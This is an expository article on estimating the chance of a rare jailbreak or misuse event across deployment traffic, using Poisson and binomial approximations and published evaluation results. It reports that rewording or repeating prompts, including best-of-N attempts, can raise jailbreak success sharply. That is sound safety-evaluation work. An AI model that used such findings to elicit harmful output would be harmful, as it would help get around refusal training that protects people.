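# Estimating the chance of a rare jailbreak or misuse event from the mean rate across varied prompts

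## What is being estimated

A large language model generates text in reply to a prompt, and developers train it to refuse certain requests, such as those for chemical weapon instructions or help defrauding someone. This training sometimes fails. A jailbreak is a prompt, often elaborately worded, that gets a harmful reply despite the training. Misuse is a wider category that includes people who simply ask for something harmful and get an answer. Developers test for both before release, and with a well-trained model they usually find a handful of harmful replies or none. After release, the public sends the model far more prompts than any test contained.

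Anthropic's *Forecasting rare language model behaviors* contrasts evaluations of thousands of examples with deployments that handle billions of queries a day. Larger tests narrow this gap but don't close it. OpenAI analysed about 1.3 million conversations to predict how new models would behave, but the method cannot measure behaviours rarer than 1 in 200,000 messages, according to *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026). If harmful replies occurred at that rate, a service that answers a billion messages a day would produce 5,000 of them daily.

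The aim is to estimate, from test results, how likely the model is to produce at least one harmful output over all the prompts it will receive. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) formalize this in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*. In their setup, an evaluator has outputs for m test queries and wants the probability that at least one of n deployment queries produces the behaviour, where n is often orders of magnitude larger than m. They assume that both sets of queries come from the same distribution, and they acknowledge that real tests can violate this.

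### The quantities and the rule

An *attempt* is one prompt sent to the model and one output sampled in reply. If the prompt comes in the middle of a conversation, it includes the conversation so far. An *event* is an attempt whose output meets a stated definition of a successful jailbreak or misuse, and the *judge* is the person or program that decides whether it does.

A flaw in either the definition of the event or the judge that applies it can make an estimate invalid. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, point out that one could define undesirable behaviour as any response containing the word "hibiscus", which would be precise but useless. The judge approximates the definition, with varying accuracy. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, scored each output 0, 0.25, 0.5,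 0.75 or 1 with a judge model and counted scores of 0.75 or higher as harmful. One reply that warned about legal penalties and then gave general steps scored exactly 0.75. With a threshold of 1, that same reply would not count as an event.

The *success probability* of prompt i, written p_i, is the probability that one attempt with that prompt is an event, which counts as a success for the attacker. Jones and colleagues call this the elicitation probability, and Angell and colleagues call it the query risk. The *mean rate*, p̄, is the average of the prompts' success probabilities, weighted by how often each prompt is sent. The *expected count*, λ, is the sum of the success probabilities over all attempts, which equals N times the mean rate for N attempts. The *chance of at least one* is the probability that a stated set of attempts contains at least one event.

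The rule that connects them fits on one line:

λ = N p̄, and the chance of at least one ≈ 1 − e^(−λ).

Estimating the chance of a rare event from the mean rate needs justifying, because it ignores everything about the individual success probabilities except their average, p̄. If the estimate is accurate, an evaluator can measure p̄ without knowing which prompts are dangerous or how dangerous they are.

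The expected number of harmful outputs, λ, is close to the chance of at least one only when λ is well below 1. Angell and colleagues imagine a million queries a day, each with a one-in-a-million probability of a harmful output. They correctly say that such a model produces one harmful output a day on average, but in a footnote they approximate the chance of at least one by this expected count, which is 1. The chance of at least one on a given day is about 63%, and more than a third of days have none.

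### Two sources of chance

The outcome of an attempt depends on chance in two ways. First, the evaluator does not know in advance which prompt someone will send. Second, the model generates its output by computing a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of one) and picking one at random according to those probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how much the picks vary. The model can therefore refuse a prompt once and comply with the same prompt the next time. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) reports how often models switched between refusing and complying at a fixed temperature. The average flip rate was 19.4% at temperature 1.0 and 7.8% at temperature 0, which is supposed to make the output deterministic.

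The mean rate combines both sources into one figure, so different populations can have the same mean. Suppose that in one population, 1 prompt in 100 succeeds on 1 attempt in 10 and the rest never succeed. Its mean rate is 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.001. In a second population, every prompt succeeds on 1 attempt in 1,000, so the mean rate is also 0.001. An evaluator who draws prompts at random and samples one output for each cannot tell these populations apart, however long the test runs, because each attempt succeeds with probability 0.001 in both. The evaluator can detect the difference only by sampling the same prompt more than once. The first population, the two-group example, is the useful one for finding where the rule works and where it fails.

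### A rate needs a unit and a population

A rate needs a unit, since "0.01%" could mean 0.01% of attempts, conversations, users or days. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT responses in sensitive conversations* measures one phenomenon in two units. It reports possible signs of psychosis or mania in about 0.01% of messages and among about 0.07% of users active in a given week. These are signs in what people write, not events in the sense used here, but the arithmetic is the same. Converting one figure to the other requires knowing how many messages people send and whether the flagged messages come from many users or a few.

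Published attack success rates can be misused in a similar way. Chouldechova and colleagues examined an older comparison by Huang and colleagues, in which one jailbreaking method scored 0.89 and another 0.31. The higher-scoring method got 392 outputs per request and the other got one, and a request counted as a success if its best-scoring output did. A prompt with a success probability of only 0.01 would yield at least one success in 392 attempts 98% of the time, so the higher score may be due in large part to the extra attempts. Such a score is already the chance of at least one success, so using it as p̄ in the rule counts the repetitions twice.

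The population of prompts matters even more than the unit. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026), the full paper behind OpenAI's deployment predictions, gives figures for GPT-5.4 on two sets of prompts. One is a sample of ordinary ChatGPT traffic, with rates per 100,000 assistant turns, where each turn is an attempt. The other is a set of "challenging prompts", which OpenAI collected because they had made a model misbehave before.

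| Kind of disallowed output, GPT-5.4 | Ordinary traffic, per 100,000 turns | Challenging prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 110.2 | 6.7% |
| Violence | 13.7 | 16.9% |
| Extremism | 4.6 | 0.0% |

No fixed factor converts the rates on challenging prompts into the rates in ordinary traffic. For violence, the challenging-prompt rate is about 1,200 times the traffic rate. Sexual content is eight times as common as violence in traffic but less than half as common on the challenging prompts. Extremism occurred 4.6 times per 100,000 turns in traffic and never on the challenging prompts. If the rule holds, 10,000 ordinary turns carry a 75% chance of at least one violence event and a 37% chance of at least one extremism event. Using the challenging-prompt rates instead would give near-certainty for violence and zero for extremism.

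Even "ordinary traffic" doesn't include every use of the model. Williams and colleagues counted only users who let OpenAI use their data, and they left out temporary chats, enterprise accounts, conversations with file attachments and all API traffic. Their rate therefore doesn't include misuse through the API.

The population can be either all traffic or only harmful requests, provided N counts the same prompts that p̄ averages over. Suppose a model receives a million prompts a day, of which 100 are harmful requests. These succeed 1% of the time, and no other prompt ever does. Over harmful requests, λ is 100 × 0.01 = 1 expected event a day. Over all traffic, the mean rate is one in a million, so λ is again 1. Multiplying the 1% rate by the million prompts would wrongly give 10,000 expected events a day.

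### Small and unequal probabilities are the normal case

Evaluators could list the bad prompts and ignore averages only if most prompts had a success probability of exactly zero and the rest succeeded nearly always. Angell and colleagues have the clearest evidence that models do not behave this way. They gave five safety-trained models 313 harmful queries from StrongREJECT, a public benchmark, with no jailbreak wording added. For each query, they took one greedy output, where the model always picks its most probable next token, and then sampled 10,000 outputs at temperature 1.0. The table gives the share of queries with at least one harmful output.

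| Model | One greedy output | 10,000 sampled outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

For Llama-3.1-8B, nearly three quarters of the queries had a success probability above zero, though for most of those this could not be seen from the single greedy output. The remaining queries may also have probabilities above zero, because a query with a success probability of 1 in 100,000 would produce no successes in 10,000 samples about nine times in ten.

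Neither column is a mean rate. The greedy output is not a random sample from the model, and the right-hand column records only whether a query succeeded at least once in 10,000 attempts, so one success counts as much as 5,000. In the two-group example, the same experiment would give 1%, ten times the mean rate.

Rewording a query in ways a user would hardly notice can also shift the probabilities by several orders of magnitude. Angell and colleagues had another model, Grok-3, write 25 rewordings of each of 309 of the queries, without attempting an attack. They estimated the success probability of each version by importance sampling, a technique for measuring probabilities too small to count directly. For one query, the estimate for Phi-4 was about one in a million with the original wording and 0.19 with the worst of the 25 rewordings. For Llama-3.1-8B, the same query went from roughly one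 in ten million to 0.28.

These are the worst of 25 versions, so they exaggerate the effect of a typical rewording, and 10,000 plain samples could not confirm estimates as low as one in ten million. High estimates are easier to check. With 100 plain samples for each of 100 queries, Llama-3.1-8B gave at least one harmful output for 11% of the queries in their original wording and 61% in their worst rewording. The same request can therefore have very different chances of producing harmful output depending on its wording, and real users will word it in many ways.

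The five models are small and have openly available weights, and the StrongREJECT figures come only from single-turn harmful requests, scored by a kind of judge that Angell and colleagues admit is fallible. The rates are therefore a poor guide to those of a large commercial model in ordinary use, but the pattern probably carries over. Jones and colleagues worked mainly with Anthropic's Claude models and also found many queries with small but nonzero success probabilities, often below 0.01, with much of the risk concentrated in the few largest.

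### Three situations

Whether an average is enough depends on how the attempts come about. In the two-group example with 1,000 attempts, λ = 1 and the rule gives 63.2%.

Suppose a fixed list of 1,000 different prompts is sent, each prompt once. If 10 of them are vulnerable, each with a 0.1 chance of producing the event, the chance that all 10 fail is 0.9^10, and the chance of at least one event is 65.1%. Jones and colleagues call this the aggregate risk and write it 1 − Π(1 − p_i), one minus the product of all the failure probabilities. They distinguish it from the worst-query risk, the largest single p_i, which here is 0.1 whether the list holds one vulnerable prompt or a hundred.

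When prompts are drawn at random, the evaluator knows the population they come from but not which ones will be drawn. Each of the 1,000 attempts draws a new prompt independently and produces the event with probability 0.001, so the chance of at least one event is 1 − 0.999^1000, or 63.2%, which matches the rule to three significant figures. The draw may include 4 vulnerable prompts or 17, and the calculation already averages over this variation.

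If somebody picks one prompt at random and sends it 1,000 times, there is a 99% chance that the prompt never succeeds and a 1% chance that it produces about 100 events. The expected count, averaged over the choice of prompt, is still 1, but the chance of at least one event is 1%. The rule overestimates this chance by a factor of 63, even though the mean rate is exactly right. If the person already knows a vulnerable prompt, the rule underestimates the chance, because the mean rate over what this person sends is 0.1 and at least one event in 1,000 attempts is almost certain.

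Live traffic mixes these situations, since people who meet a refusal often try again. Tests are usually closer to one of them. Williams and colleagues drew user turns evenly from past traffic and had the new model write one reply to each. This is close to random draws, so a rate from that kind of sample can be used as p̄ in the rule. Angell and colleagues repeated each of 313 prompts 10,000 times, so their 74.0% figure can't be used as p̄.

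## When the number of events is close to a Poisson count

If we send each prompt in a fixed list of n prompts once, and the attempts are independent, the number of events, W, follows the *Poisson binomial distribution*. Independence means that the outcome of one attempt doesn't change the success probability of another. Attempts that share a cause break this assumption and need other methods. Despite the distribution's name, W is not a Poisson count, and it is binomial only if all the success probabilities are equal. *The Poisson binomial distribution* (Tang and Tang, 2019) traces the model to Poisson, who let the probability of success vary from trial to trial.

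The mean of W is the expected count, λ. Each attempt contributes p_i(1 − p_i) to the variance, so

variance of W = Σp_i(1 − p_i) = λ − Σp_i².

A Poisson count with the same mean has variance λ, and the variance of W is smaller by Σp_i². For a given mean, this shortfall grows as the probabilities become more unequal. For example, if one prompt always succeeds and the others never do, the count is exactly 1 every time, so its variance is 0.

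The sum Σp_i² also controls how well a Poisson count approximates the whole distribution of W, and not only its variance.

### A distance between distributions

We can measure the error in the Poisson approximation by the *total variation distance* between the Poisson distribution and the true distribution of the count. This is the largest difference between the two distributions in the probability of any set of counts, such as "exactly one", "three or more" or "an even number". If the distance is 0.01, any probability calculated from the Poisson distribution is wrong by at most one percentage point.

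The same number is half the sum, over all counts k, of the absolute difference between the two probabilities of k. *Poisson Approximation of prime divisors of shifted primes* (2024) has a short proof. The set with the largest difference contains every count that is more probable under the first distribution than under the second. Each distribution's probabilities add up to 1, so the first distribution's excess on that set equals its deficit on all other counts. The sum of absolute differences is therefore twice the largest difference.

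Some sources leave out the halving, so their bounds are twice as large. Le Cam's *An Approximation Theorem for the Poisson Binomial Distribution* (1960) uses a norm equal to twice the distance defined here, so its bound is 2Σp_i². Weisstein's MathWorld entry, *Le Cam's Inequality*, also gives 2Σp_i², because it bounds the full sum rather than half of it. Anyone who takes a bound from one source and a definition from another can easily be wrong by a factor of 2.

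### Le Cam's theorem and a proof

In terms of the halved distance, Le Cam's theorem is:

distance between W and a Poisson count with mean λ ≤ Σp_i².

His methods were fairly complicated, but *Stein's Method for Multivariate Extremes* (2013) reproduces a much simpler argument that Serfling published in 1975. Serfling builds W and a Poisson count from the same random numbers so that they are usually equal.

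Suppose a single prompt has success probability p, and let U be a random number drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. The attempt is an event if U is at least 1 − p, which happens with probability p. The same U also determines a Poisson count with mean p. The count is 0 if U is below e^(−p), 1 if U falls in the next stretch, of length p·e^(−p), and 2 or more if U is higher still.

Because e^(−p) is slightly larger than 1 − p, the attempt and its Poisson partner are both 0 whenever U is below 1 − p. They are both 1 on the stretch of length p·e^(−p). Everywhere else they differ, and the probability of that is

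1 − (1 − p) − p·e^(−p) = p(1 − e^(−p)) ≤ p²,

where the last step uses the fact that 1 − e^(−p) is never more than p. For p = 0.1, the two are both 0 with probability 0.9, both 1 with probability 0.0905, and different with probability 0.0095, just under p² = 0.01.

We do this for every prompt, drawing a new, independent U each time, so the Poisson partners are independent. A sum of independent Poisson counts is also Poisson, so their total, Y, is a Poisson count with mean λ. W and Y can differ only if at least one attempt differs from its partner. The probability of that is at most the sum of the probabilities for the individual attempts, which is at most Σp_i².

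For any set of counts, such as "three or more", W can fall inside the set while Y falls outside it only if W and Y differ. The probability that W falls in the set therefore differs from the probability that Y does by at most Σp_i². This holds for every set, so the distance is also at most Σp_i².

The proof does not require the number of trials, n, to be large. *Poisson approximation by coupling* (2026) contrasts this with the usual undergraduate treatment, which proves convergence as n goes to infinity but does not bound the error for any finite n.

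### Barbour and Hall's bounds

Le Cam's bound is poor when λ is large. For 1,000 prompts that each succeed with probability 0.1, Σp_i² is 10, which is useless as a bound because two probabilities can't differ by more than 1. The proof counts every mismatch as an error in the total, although a mismatch that adds one to the Poisson count can cancel another that removes one.

Barbour and Hall (1984), in *On the rate of Poisson convergence*, took this cancellation into account. Choi and Xia (2002), in *Approximating the Number of Successes in Independent Trials*, quote their result in both directions:

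(1/32) · min(1, 1/λ) · Σp_i² ≤ distance ≤ ((1 − e^(−λ))/λ) · Σp_i².

For the 1,000 prompts, the upper bound is 0.1 instead of 10.

The upper bound comes from the Chen–Stein method. *An Information-Theoretic Perspective of the Poisson Approximation via the Chen-Stein Method* (Sason, 2012) gives the identity behind it, which is that a count Z is Poisson with mean λ exactly when λ·f(Z + 1) and Z·f(Z) have the same average for every bounded function f. For W, the two averages differ slightly, by a sum over prompts in which prompt i contributes p_i² times the average change in f when its argument goes up by one. For any set of counts, one choice of f makes this difference equal to the error in the set's probability. That f never changes by more than (1 − e^(−λ))/λ in one step, so the error is at most that amount times Σp_i².

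The upper bound can't be improved in general, because a list with one prompt attains it. If that prompt has success probability 0.5, the distance to a Poisson count with mean 0.5 is 0.5 × (1 − e^(−0.5)) = 0.197, which equals the bound. This example shows that the extra 2 in the denominator in Tang and Tang's survey is an error, since it would put the distance at no more than 0.098. *Distances in m-ary recursive trees* (2026) states the theorem with the constant used above.

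The lower bound shows that the Poisson count is a bad fit when Σp_i²/λ is large, so no better proof could make the approximation accurate for those lists of prompts. However, the factor of 32 between the two bounds overstates the uncertainty about the error. *A Charlier-Parseval approach to Poisson approximation and its applications* (Zacharovas and Hwang, 2008) gives a limiting value of about 0.242 times Σp_i²/λ when that ratio is small and λ is large. For λ = 1, the factor works out at 0.276. In practice, the error is often a bit under half of the upper bound.

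### The largest success probability as a limit on the error

The ratio Σp_i²/λ has a simple meaning. Write it as Σ(p_i/λ)·p_i. The weight p_i/λ is the share of the expected count that comes from prompt i, and the weights add up to 1, so the ratio is a weighted average of the success probabilities. An average can't be larger than the largest number in it, and 1 − e^(−λ) is less than 1. Therefore

the error of the Poisson approximation is never more than the largest p_i.

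Le Cam had already proved a bound of this form with a constant of 9 in his norm (4.5 in the distance used here), and he remarked that the constant was certainly much too large. Barbour and Hall's bound reduces the 4.5 to 1.

The rule applies to any number of prompts, and some can be a thousand times as dangerous as others, as long as no single prompt is likely to succeed. With only ten prompts, each with a success probability of 0.01, the error is below 0.001.

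Even this condition is stricter than necessary when λ is large. Le Cam pointed out that a few fairly large probabilities don't harm the approximation if they contribute little to λ. Suppose λ, the expected count, is 20, one prompt has a success probability of 0.5, and the rest have tiny probabilities. The largest p_i is 0.5, but the Barbour–Hall bound is only about 0.5²/20 = 0.0125.

### Three lists with the same mean rate

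If three lists of 10,000 prompts each have a mean rate of 0.0001, the expected count is 1 for each list, so the Poisson approximation is the same for all three.

- List A: every prompt has a success probability of 0.0001.
- List B: 9,000 prompts have 0.00001, 990 have 0.0005 and 10 have 0.0415.
- List C: one prompt has 0.5, and the other 9,999 share the remaining 0.5 equally, at about 0.00005 each.

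For list A, Σp_i² is 10,000 × 0.0001² = 0.0001. For list B, the three groups contribute 0.0000009, 0.0002475 and 0.0172225, for a total of 0.01747. For list C, the one likely prompt contributes 0.25 and the others together contribute 0.000025. Multiplying each sum by (1 − e^(−λ))/λ, which is 0.632 when λ = 1, gives the bounds in the table. The last column shows the actual distance, calculated from the distributions.

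| List | Largest p_i | Σp_i² | Barbour–Hall bound | Actual distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.0001 | 0.0001 | 0.00006 | 0.00003 |
| B | 0.0415 | 0.0175 | 0.011 | 0.005 |
| C | 0.5 | 0.2500 | 0.16 | 0.09 |

The Poisson approximation is practically exact for list A. For list B, where the highest success probability is more than 4,000 times the lowest, the probability it gives for any statement about the count is still within half a percentage point of the true value. Ten prompts cause nearly all of that error. They account for 41.5% of the expected count but 98.6% of Σp_i², because squaring gives more weight to large probabilities.

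The Poisson count is less accurate for List C. It gives a 36.8% probability of exactly one event, while the true probability is 45.5%. For three or more events, it gives 8.0%, while the true probability is 5.2%. Its probability of at least one event is off by 6.5 percentage points.

The total variation distance limits the absolute error in a probability, but the relative error can be much larger. For five or more events on list C, the Poisson probability is 0.37% and the true one is 0.10%. The difference is about a quarter of a percentage point, well inside the bound, but the Poisson probability is nearly four times the true one. An evaluator who cares about a very unlikely number of events therefore can't rely on a small total variation distance alone.

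Lists like B and C are plausible, since Jones and colleagues found that a few queries can account for much of the risk. Σp_i²/λ is then large compared with the mean rate. If those few queries have success probabilities of around 0.01, the error is still at most about 0.01. If their probabilities are around 0.3, about as high as for the worst rewording in Angell and colleagues' tests, the approximation needs a correction.

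The results above are for a fixed list of prompts. If the prompts are drawn at random instead, the theorem applies with p̄ in place of every p_i. With 10,000 random draws from list C, with replacement, the number of events is as close to a Poisson count as it is for list A. The prompt that is likely to produce an event may be drawn twice or not at all, and this extra variation makes up for the lower variance of the fixed list.

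### Taking out the likely prompts

We can fix the approximation for List C by treating the prompt with a success probability of 0.5 exactly and using the Poisson approximation only for the other 9,999 prompts. Their expected count is 0.5 and their Σp_i² is 0.000025, so their Barbour–Hall bound is 0.00002. The same bound holds for the total count because the prompt treated exactly adds no error.

The calculation is short. Write q(k) for the probability that a Poisson count with mean 0.5 equals k. The total can reach k in two ways: the likely prompt fails and the rest produce k events, or it succeeds and the rest produce k − 1. So

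probability of k events = 0.5·q(k) + 0.5·q(k − 1).

For k = 1 this is 0.5 × 0.607 + 0.5 × 0.303 = 0.455, the true figure given above.

The same method works for list B. The number of successes among the ten most dangerous prompts is binomial, with 10 trials and probability 0.0415. The remaining 9,990 prompts have an expected count of 0.585, and the bound on their Poisson approximation error is about 0.0002, down from 0.011 for the whole list. When the most dangerous prompts have different probabilities, an evaluator can calculate the exact distribution of their successes by adding one prompt at a time, which takes little computation for a few dozen prompts.

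The number of prompts to remove depends on how much error is acceptable. By the rule about the largest p_i, removing every prompt with a p_i above 0.01 leaves an error of at most 0.01. The evaluator has to know which prompts these are, but prompts with a high p_i are the easiest to find. For example, five attempts with a prompt whose p_i is 0.5 produce at least one event 97% of the time.

### When a binomial fits better

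The Poisson count has one adjustable number, its mean, and its variance is always a bit too large for W. A binomial distribution has two adjustable numbers, the number of trials m and the probability per trial, so it can match the variance as well. Setting the mean to λ and the variance to λ − Σp_i² gives m of about λ²/Σp_i². This m is a fitted value, not a count of the prompts on the list. For list C, m is 4, and a binomial with 4 trials at probability 0.25 is within 0.04 of the true distribution, while the Poisson count is off by 0.09.

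Choi and Xia work through a case with larger probabilities, with 70 trials at 0.1, nine at 1/3 and two at about 0.71. The expected count is 11.4. The Poisson approximation is off by 6.6 percentage points. A binomial with the actual 81 trials is off by 2.9 points, and the fitted binomial, with 48 trials at 0.238, is off by 0.48.

They also prove that if λ is at least 6 and the list of n prompts is long enough, the binomial with n trials and probability λ/n is always closer to W than the Poisson count is. The list need not be very long, since 49 prompts are enough when λ is between 6 and 7. The theorem doesn't cover lists with λ = 1, such as A, B and C. For the tails, meaning counts of at most λ − 1 or at least λ + 1, Hoeffding had already shown that the binomial is closer, even for shorter lists and smaller λ.

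The n-trial binomial is not always noticeably more accurate than the Poisson count. *Local Node Differential Privacy* (2026) restates a bound by Ehm in which the binomial's error depends on Σ(p_i − p̄)², the spread of the probabilities around their mean, so the error is zero when the probabilities are all equal. But list B's spread is almost as large as its Σp_i², and Ehm's bound for it is 0.01098, against 0.01104 for the Poisson count. The two bounds are close because a binomial with 10,000 trials at probability 0.0001 is practically a Poisson count.

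The n-trial binomial is worth using when success is common and the prompts are fairly similar. Williams and colleagues' set of challenging prompts, on which GPT-5.4 produced violent content 16.9% of the time, may be an example. With a mean rate that high, Σp_i²/λ can't be less than 0.169. If every prompt on a long list had that same probability, the binomial would be exact and the Poisson count would be off by roughly 4.5 percentage points. For ordinary traffic, with rates of a few per 100,000, the choice between them makes no practical difference unless some prompts are individually likely to succeed.

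### If every success probability were known

An evaluator who knew every p_i could calculate the probability of k events exactly, without an approximation. The textbook formula adds up a term for every possible set of k prompts, and with 10,000 prompts there are about 8 × 10^17 sets of five. *Quantifying Uncertainty in Future Event Counts at Interim Analyses of Time-to-Event Trials* (2026), which works with the same distribution in clinical trials, calls this enumeration infeasible for lists of even moderate size and points to faster exact methods.

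The most direct of these adds one prompt at a time. After i prompts, the count is k either because it was k already and prompt i failed, or because it was k − 1 and prompt i succeeded:

P_i(k) = (1 − p_i)·P_(i−1)(k) + p_i·P_(i−1)(k − 1).

For 10,000 prompts this takes about 50 million small steps, or far fewer if you only need counts up to about 20. The R package poibin implements another method, based on the Fourier transform, according to *An Accurate Computational Approach for Partial Likelihood Using Poisson-Binomial Distributions* (2025).

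The p_i are unknown. Estimating a single success probability of 0.0001 to within about 10% requires roughly 100 events, which takes a million attempts with that one prompt. Doing this for every prompt on list A would take ten billion attempts. Estimating the mean rate of the whole list equally well takes a million attempts in total, or 100 passes through the list. The Poisson approximation is useful because it needs only the mean rate.

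The mean rate alone doesn't show whether the approximation is safe, since lists A, B and C all have the same mean rate. An evaluator can check this without estimating each p_i by trying every prompt twice, independently. Prompt i succeeds both times with probability p_i², so the expected number of prompts that succeed twice is Σp_i², the same sum that appears in the bounds. When λ is 1, one double pass gives too little data. Over 100 double passes, which take two million attempts, the evaluator would expect about 25 double successes with list C and one or two with list B, and would almost certainly see none with list A.

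## From the mean rate to the chance of at least one event

Le Cam's theorem bounds the error of the Poisson approximation for the probability of any statement about the number of events. Evaluators usually care about the chance of at least one event, and for that we can calculate the error and its direction directly.

### The exact formula and its limits

For a fixed list of independent attempts, the exact figure is one minus the product of the failure probabilities:

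chance of at least one = 1 − Π(1 − p_i).

To compare this with 1 − e^(−λ), we take the logarithm of the product, which turns it into a sum. For any p below 1,

ln(1 − p) = −p − p²/2 − p³/3 − …

Over the whole list, the first terms add up to −λ. Write S for the size of everything that follows, so that S = Σp_i²/2 + Σp_i³/3 + … Then

Π(1 − p_i) = e^(−λ) · e^(−S).

S is never negative, so the probability of no event is at most e^(−λ), and the chance of at least one is at least 1 − e^(−λ). For a fixed list, then, the rule can give too low a figure but never too high a one. The shortfall is e^(−λ)(1 − e^(−S)). When the success probabilities are small, this is approximately

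e^(−λ) · Σp_i²/2.

The upper limit doesn't need logarithms. The number of events is at least 1 whenever there is an event, and 0 otherwise, so its mean can't be smaller than the chance of at least one. The mean is λ, and no probability exceeds 1, so

1 − e^(−λ) ≤ chance of at least one ≤ the smaller of 1 and λ.

We can't narrow this range from λ alone. With a long enough list of equally unlikely prompts, the chance gets as close as we like to the lower end. If λ is at most 1, the chance reaches the upper end when one prompt has success probability λ and the others never succeed. In relative terms, the range is widest at λ = 1, where it runs from 63.2% to 100%, so the true chance for a fixed list is never more than 1.58 times the rule's figure, however unequal the prompts are.

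If we also know the largest success probability, p_max, we can bound the shortfall much more tightly. Σp_i² is at most λ·p_max, and λe^(−λ) is never more than 0.368, so the shortfall is at most 0.184 · p_max/(1 − p_max). If no prompt has more than a one in ten chance of success, the rule's estimate is at most about 2 percentage points too low. The general bound in the previous section, which covers every statement about the count, allows an error of 10 points.

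The table applies this to lists A, B and C, each with 10,000 prompts and λ = 1. The last row adds a list with one prompt that always succeeds and 9,999 that never do. The rule gives 63.2% for all four.

| List | Exact chance of at least one | Shortfall of the rule, in points | e^(−λ) Σp_i²/2, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 63.2% | 0.002 | 0.002 |
| B | 63.5% | 0.33 | 0.32 |
| C | 69.7% | 6.5 | 4.6 |
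| One certain prompt | 100% | 36.8 | 18.4 |

The approximate shortfall is accurate for lists A and B. It is too small for list C because the cubes and higher powers matter when a prompt succeeds half the time. For the prompt that always succeeds, it is only half the true value.

### Unequal prompts raise the chance

List A has the lowest chance in the table, and no other list of 10,000 prompts with the same mean rate has a lower one. The proof compares two kinds of average. The geometric mean of n numbers is the nth root of their product. For numbers that aren't negative, it is never larger than the ordinary mean, and the two are equal only when all the numbers are the same. The failure probabilities 1 − p_i have an ordinary mean of 1 − p̄, so

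Π(1 − p_i) ≤ (1 − p̄)^n.

The chance of at least one event is therefore at least 1 − (1 − p̄)^n, and it equals this minimum only if every prompt has success probability p̄.

An example with two prompts shows why. If each succeeds with probability 0.1, the expected count is 0.2 and the chance of at least one event is 19%. If one succeeds with probability 0.2 and the other never does, the expected count is still 0.2, but the chance is 20%. The one-point difference is the chance that both prompts succeed in the first case, because a second success adds to the expected count but not to the chance of at least one event.

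In general, the chance of at least one event equals λ minus the expected number of events after the first. A prompt sent once can produce at most one event, so concentrating the same λ in fewer prompts lowers the expected number of extra events. This number is 0.37 for list A, 0.30 for list C and zero for the list with one prompt that is certain to produce an event.

Hoeffding (1956), in *On the Distribution of the Number of Successes in Independent Trials*, proved a more general result. For a given mean λ and any whole numbers a and b with a ≤ λ ≤ b, the probability that the count is between a and b, inclusive, is lowest when all the success probabilities are equal, unless the range covers every possible count. The range from 1 to n gives the result above, but only when λ is at least 1, because a smaller λ falls outside the range. The proof by geometric means works for any λ.

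Hoeffding's theorem also shows that the effect reverses for larger counts. When λ is 1, the range of counts from 0 to 1 includes the mean, so prompts with equal probabilities have the lowest chance of at most one event and the highest chance of two or more. The chance of two or more is 26.4% for list A, 24.2% for list C and zero for the list with one certain prompt. Evaluators therefore can't assume that unequal probabilities make repeated incidents more likely.

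### Prompts drawn at random

The product formula suits an evaluator who replays a saved log and knows which prompts it contains. If prompts are drawn at random, each attempt's success probability is a random number with mean p̄, so the attempt succeeds with probability p̄ when we average over the draw.

The attempts are also independent of one another, because the draws are. *Sharp multiple testing boundary for sparse sequences* (2021), a statistics paper, proves both facts in a short lemma. Together they mean that the number of events in N attempts is exactly binomial, with N trials at probability p̄, and

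chance of at least one = 1 − (1 − p̄)^N.

The formula no longer depends on how much the success probabilities vary among the prompts. It gives the lowest chance of at least one event that a fixed list of N prompts with the same mean rate could have. The rule 1 − e^(−λ) is again slightly too low, but only by about e^(−λ)·λp̄/2, which is 0.02 percentage points for a mean rate of 0.001 and 1,000 attempts.

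We can check this in the two-group example. If 1,000 random prompts include v vulnerable ones, the probability of no event is 0.9^v, which we need to average over all possible samples. Each prompt contributes a factor of 1 with probability 0.99 and a factor of 0.9 with probability 0.01, which averages to 0.999. The overall probability of no event is therefore 0.999^1000, which gives the same 63.2% chance of at least one event as before.

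A fixed list with exactly 10 vulnerable prompts has a higher chance of at least one event, 65.1%. Random draws also include 10 vulnerable prompts on average, but having fewer than 10 lowers the chance by more than having extra ones raises it. For example, the chance is 41% with 5 vulnerable prompts and 79% with 15, and the average of the two is 60%, below the 65.1% for exactly 10.

The list with one certain prompt is the most extreme case of this effect. Sending every prompt on the list once makes an event certain, but drawing 10,000 prompts from it at random, with replacement, gives a 63.2% chance of at least one event, because the draws miss the certain prompt 36.8% of the time. Tang and Tang compare this kind of difference to survey sampling, where taking people from each community gives a less variable total than a simple random sample.

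Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, derive the same formula for jailbreaks. They assume that success probabilities across harmful queries follow a Beta distribution, a family of curves between 0 and 1 with two shape parameters, α and β, and a mean of α/(α + β). If each harmful prompt attacks a new, randomly chosen query, the chance of at least one jailbreak in N attempts is

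1 − (β/(α + β))^N.

This depends on α and β only through the mean. In a simulation, Feng and colleagues use α = 0.4 and β = 4, which gives a mean of 9.1%, with most queries well below it and a few far above. Twenty attempts then have an 85% chance of at least one success. With α = 4 and β = 40, the queries are much more alike, but the mean and the 85% chance are the same. The chance would differ between the two populations if all twenty attempts targeted the same query, a case that Feng and colleagues treat separately.

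Their formula needs one correction for live traffic. They define N as the number of prompts in a stream where each prompt is harmful with probability p_h and otherwise benign, but p_h doesn't appear in the formula. The formula is right if N counts only the harmful prompts. If N counts the whole stream, the mean rate is p_h times the mean rate for harmful prompts.

Jones and colleagues use simulation instead. They draw a success probability for each deployment query from a forecast distribution and put these values into the product formula. The result varies from one simulated set of queries to the next, and its average over many sets is 1 − (1 − p̄)^n, where p̄ is the mean of the forecast distribution. The simulation shows how much the risk depends on which queries arrive, but p̄ and n are enough to calculate the overall chance.

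### Converting in both directions

The table gives the chance of at least one event for a range of expected counts. The middle column applies to random draws with a small mean rate and to fixed lists in which no prompt is likely to produce the event. The last column gives the highest chance an uneven fixed list could reach.

| Expected count, λ | Chance of at least one, 1 − e^(−λ) | Upper limit for a fixed list |
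|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.995% | 1% |
| 0.1 | 9.5% | 10% |
| 0.5 | 39.3% | 50% |
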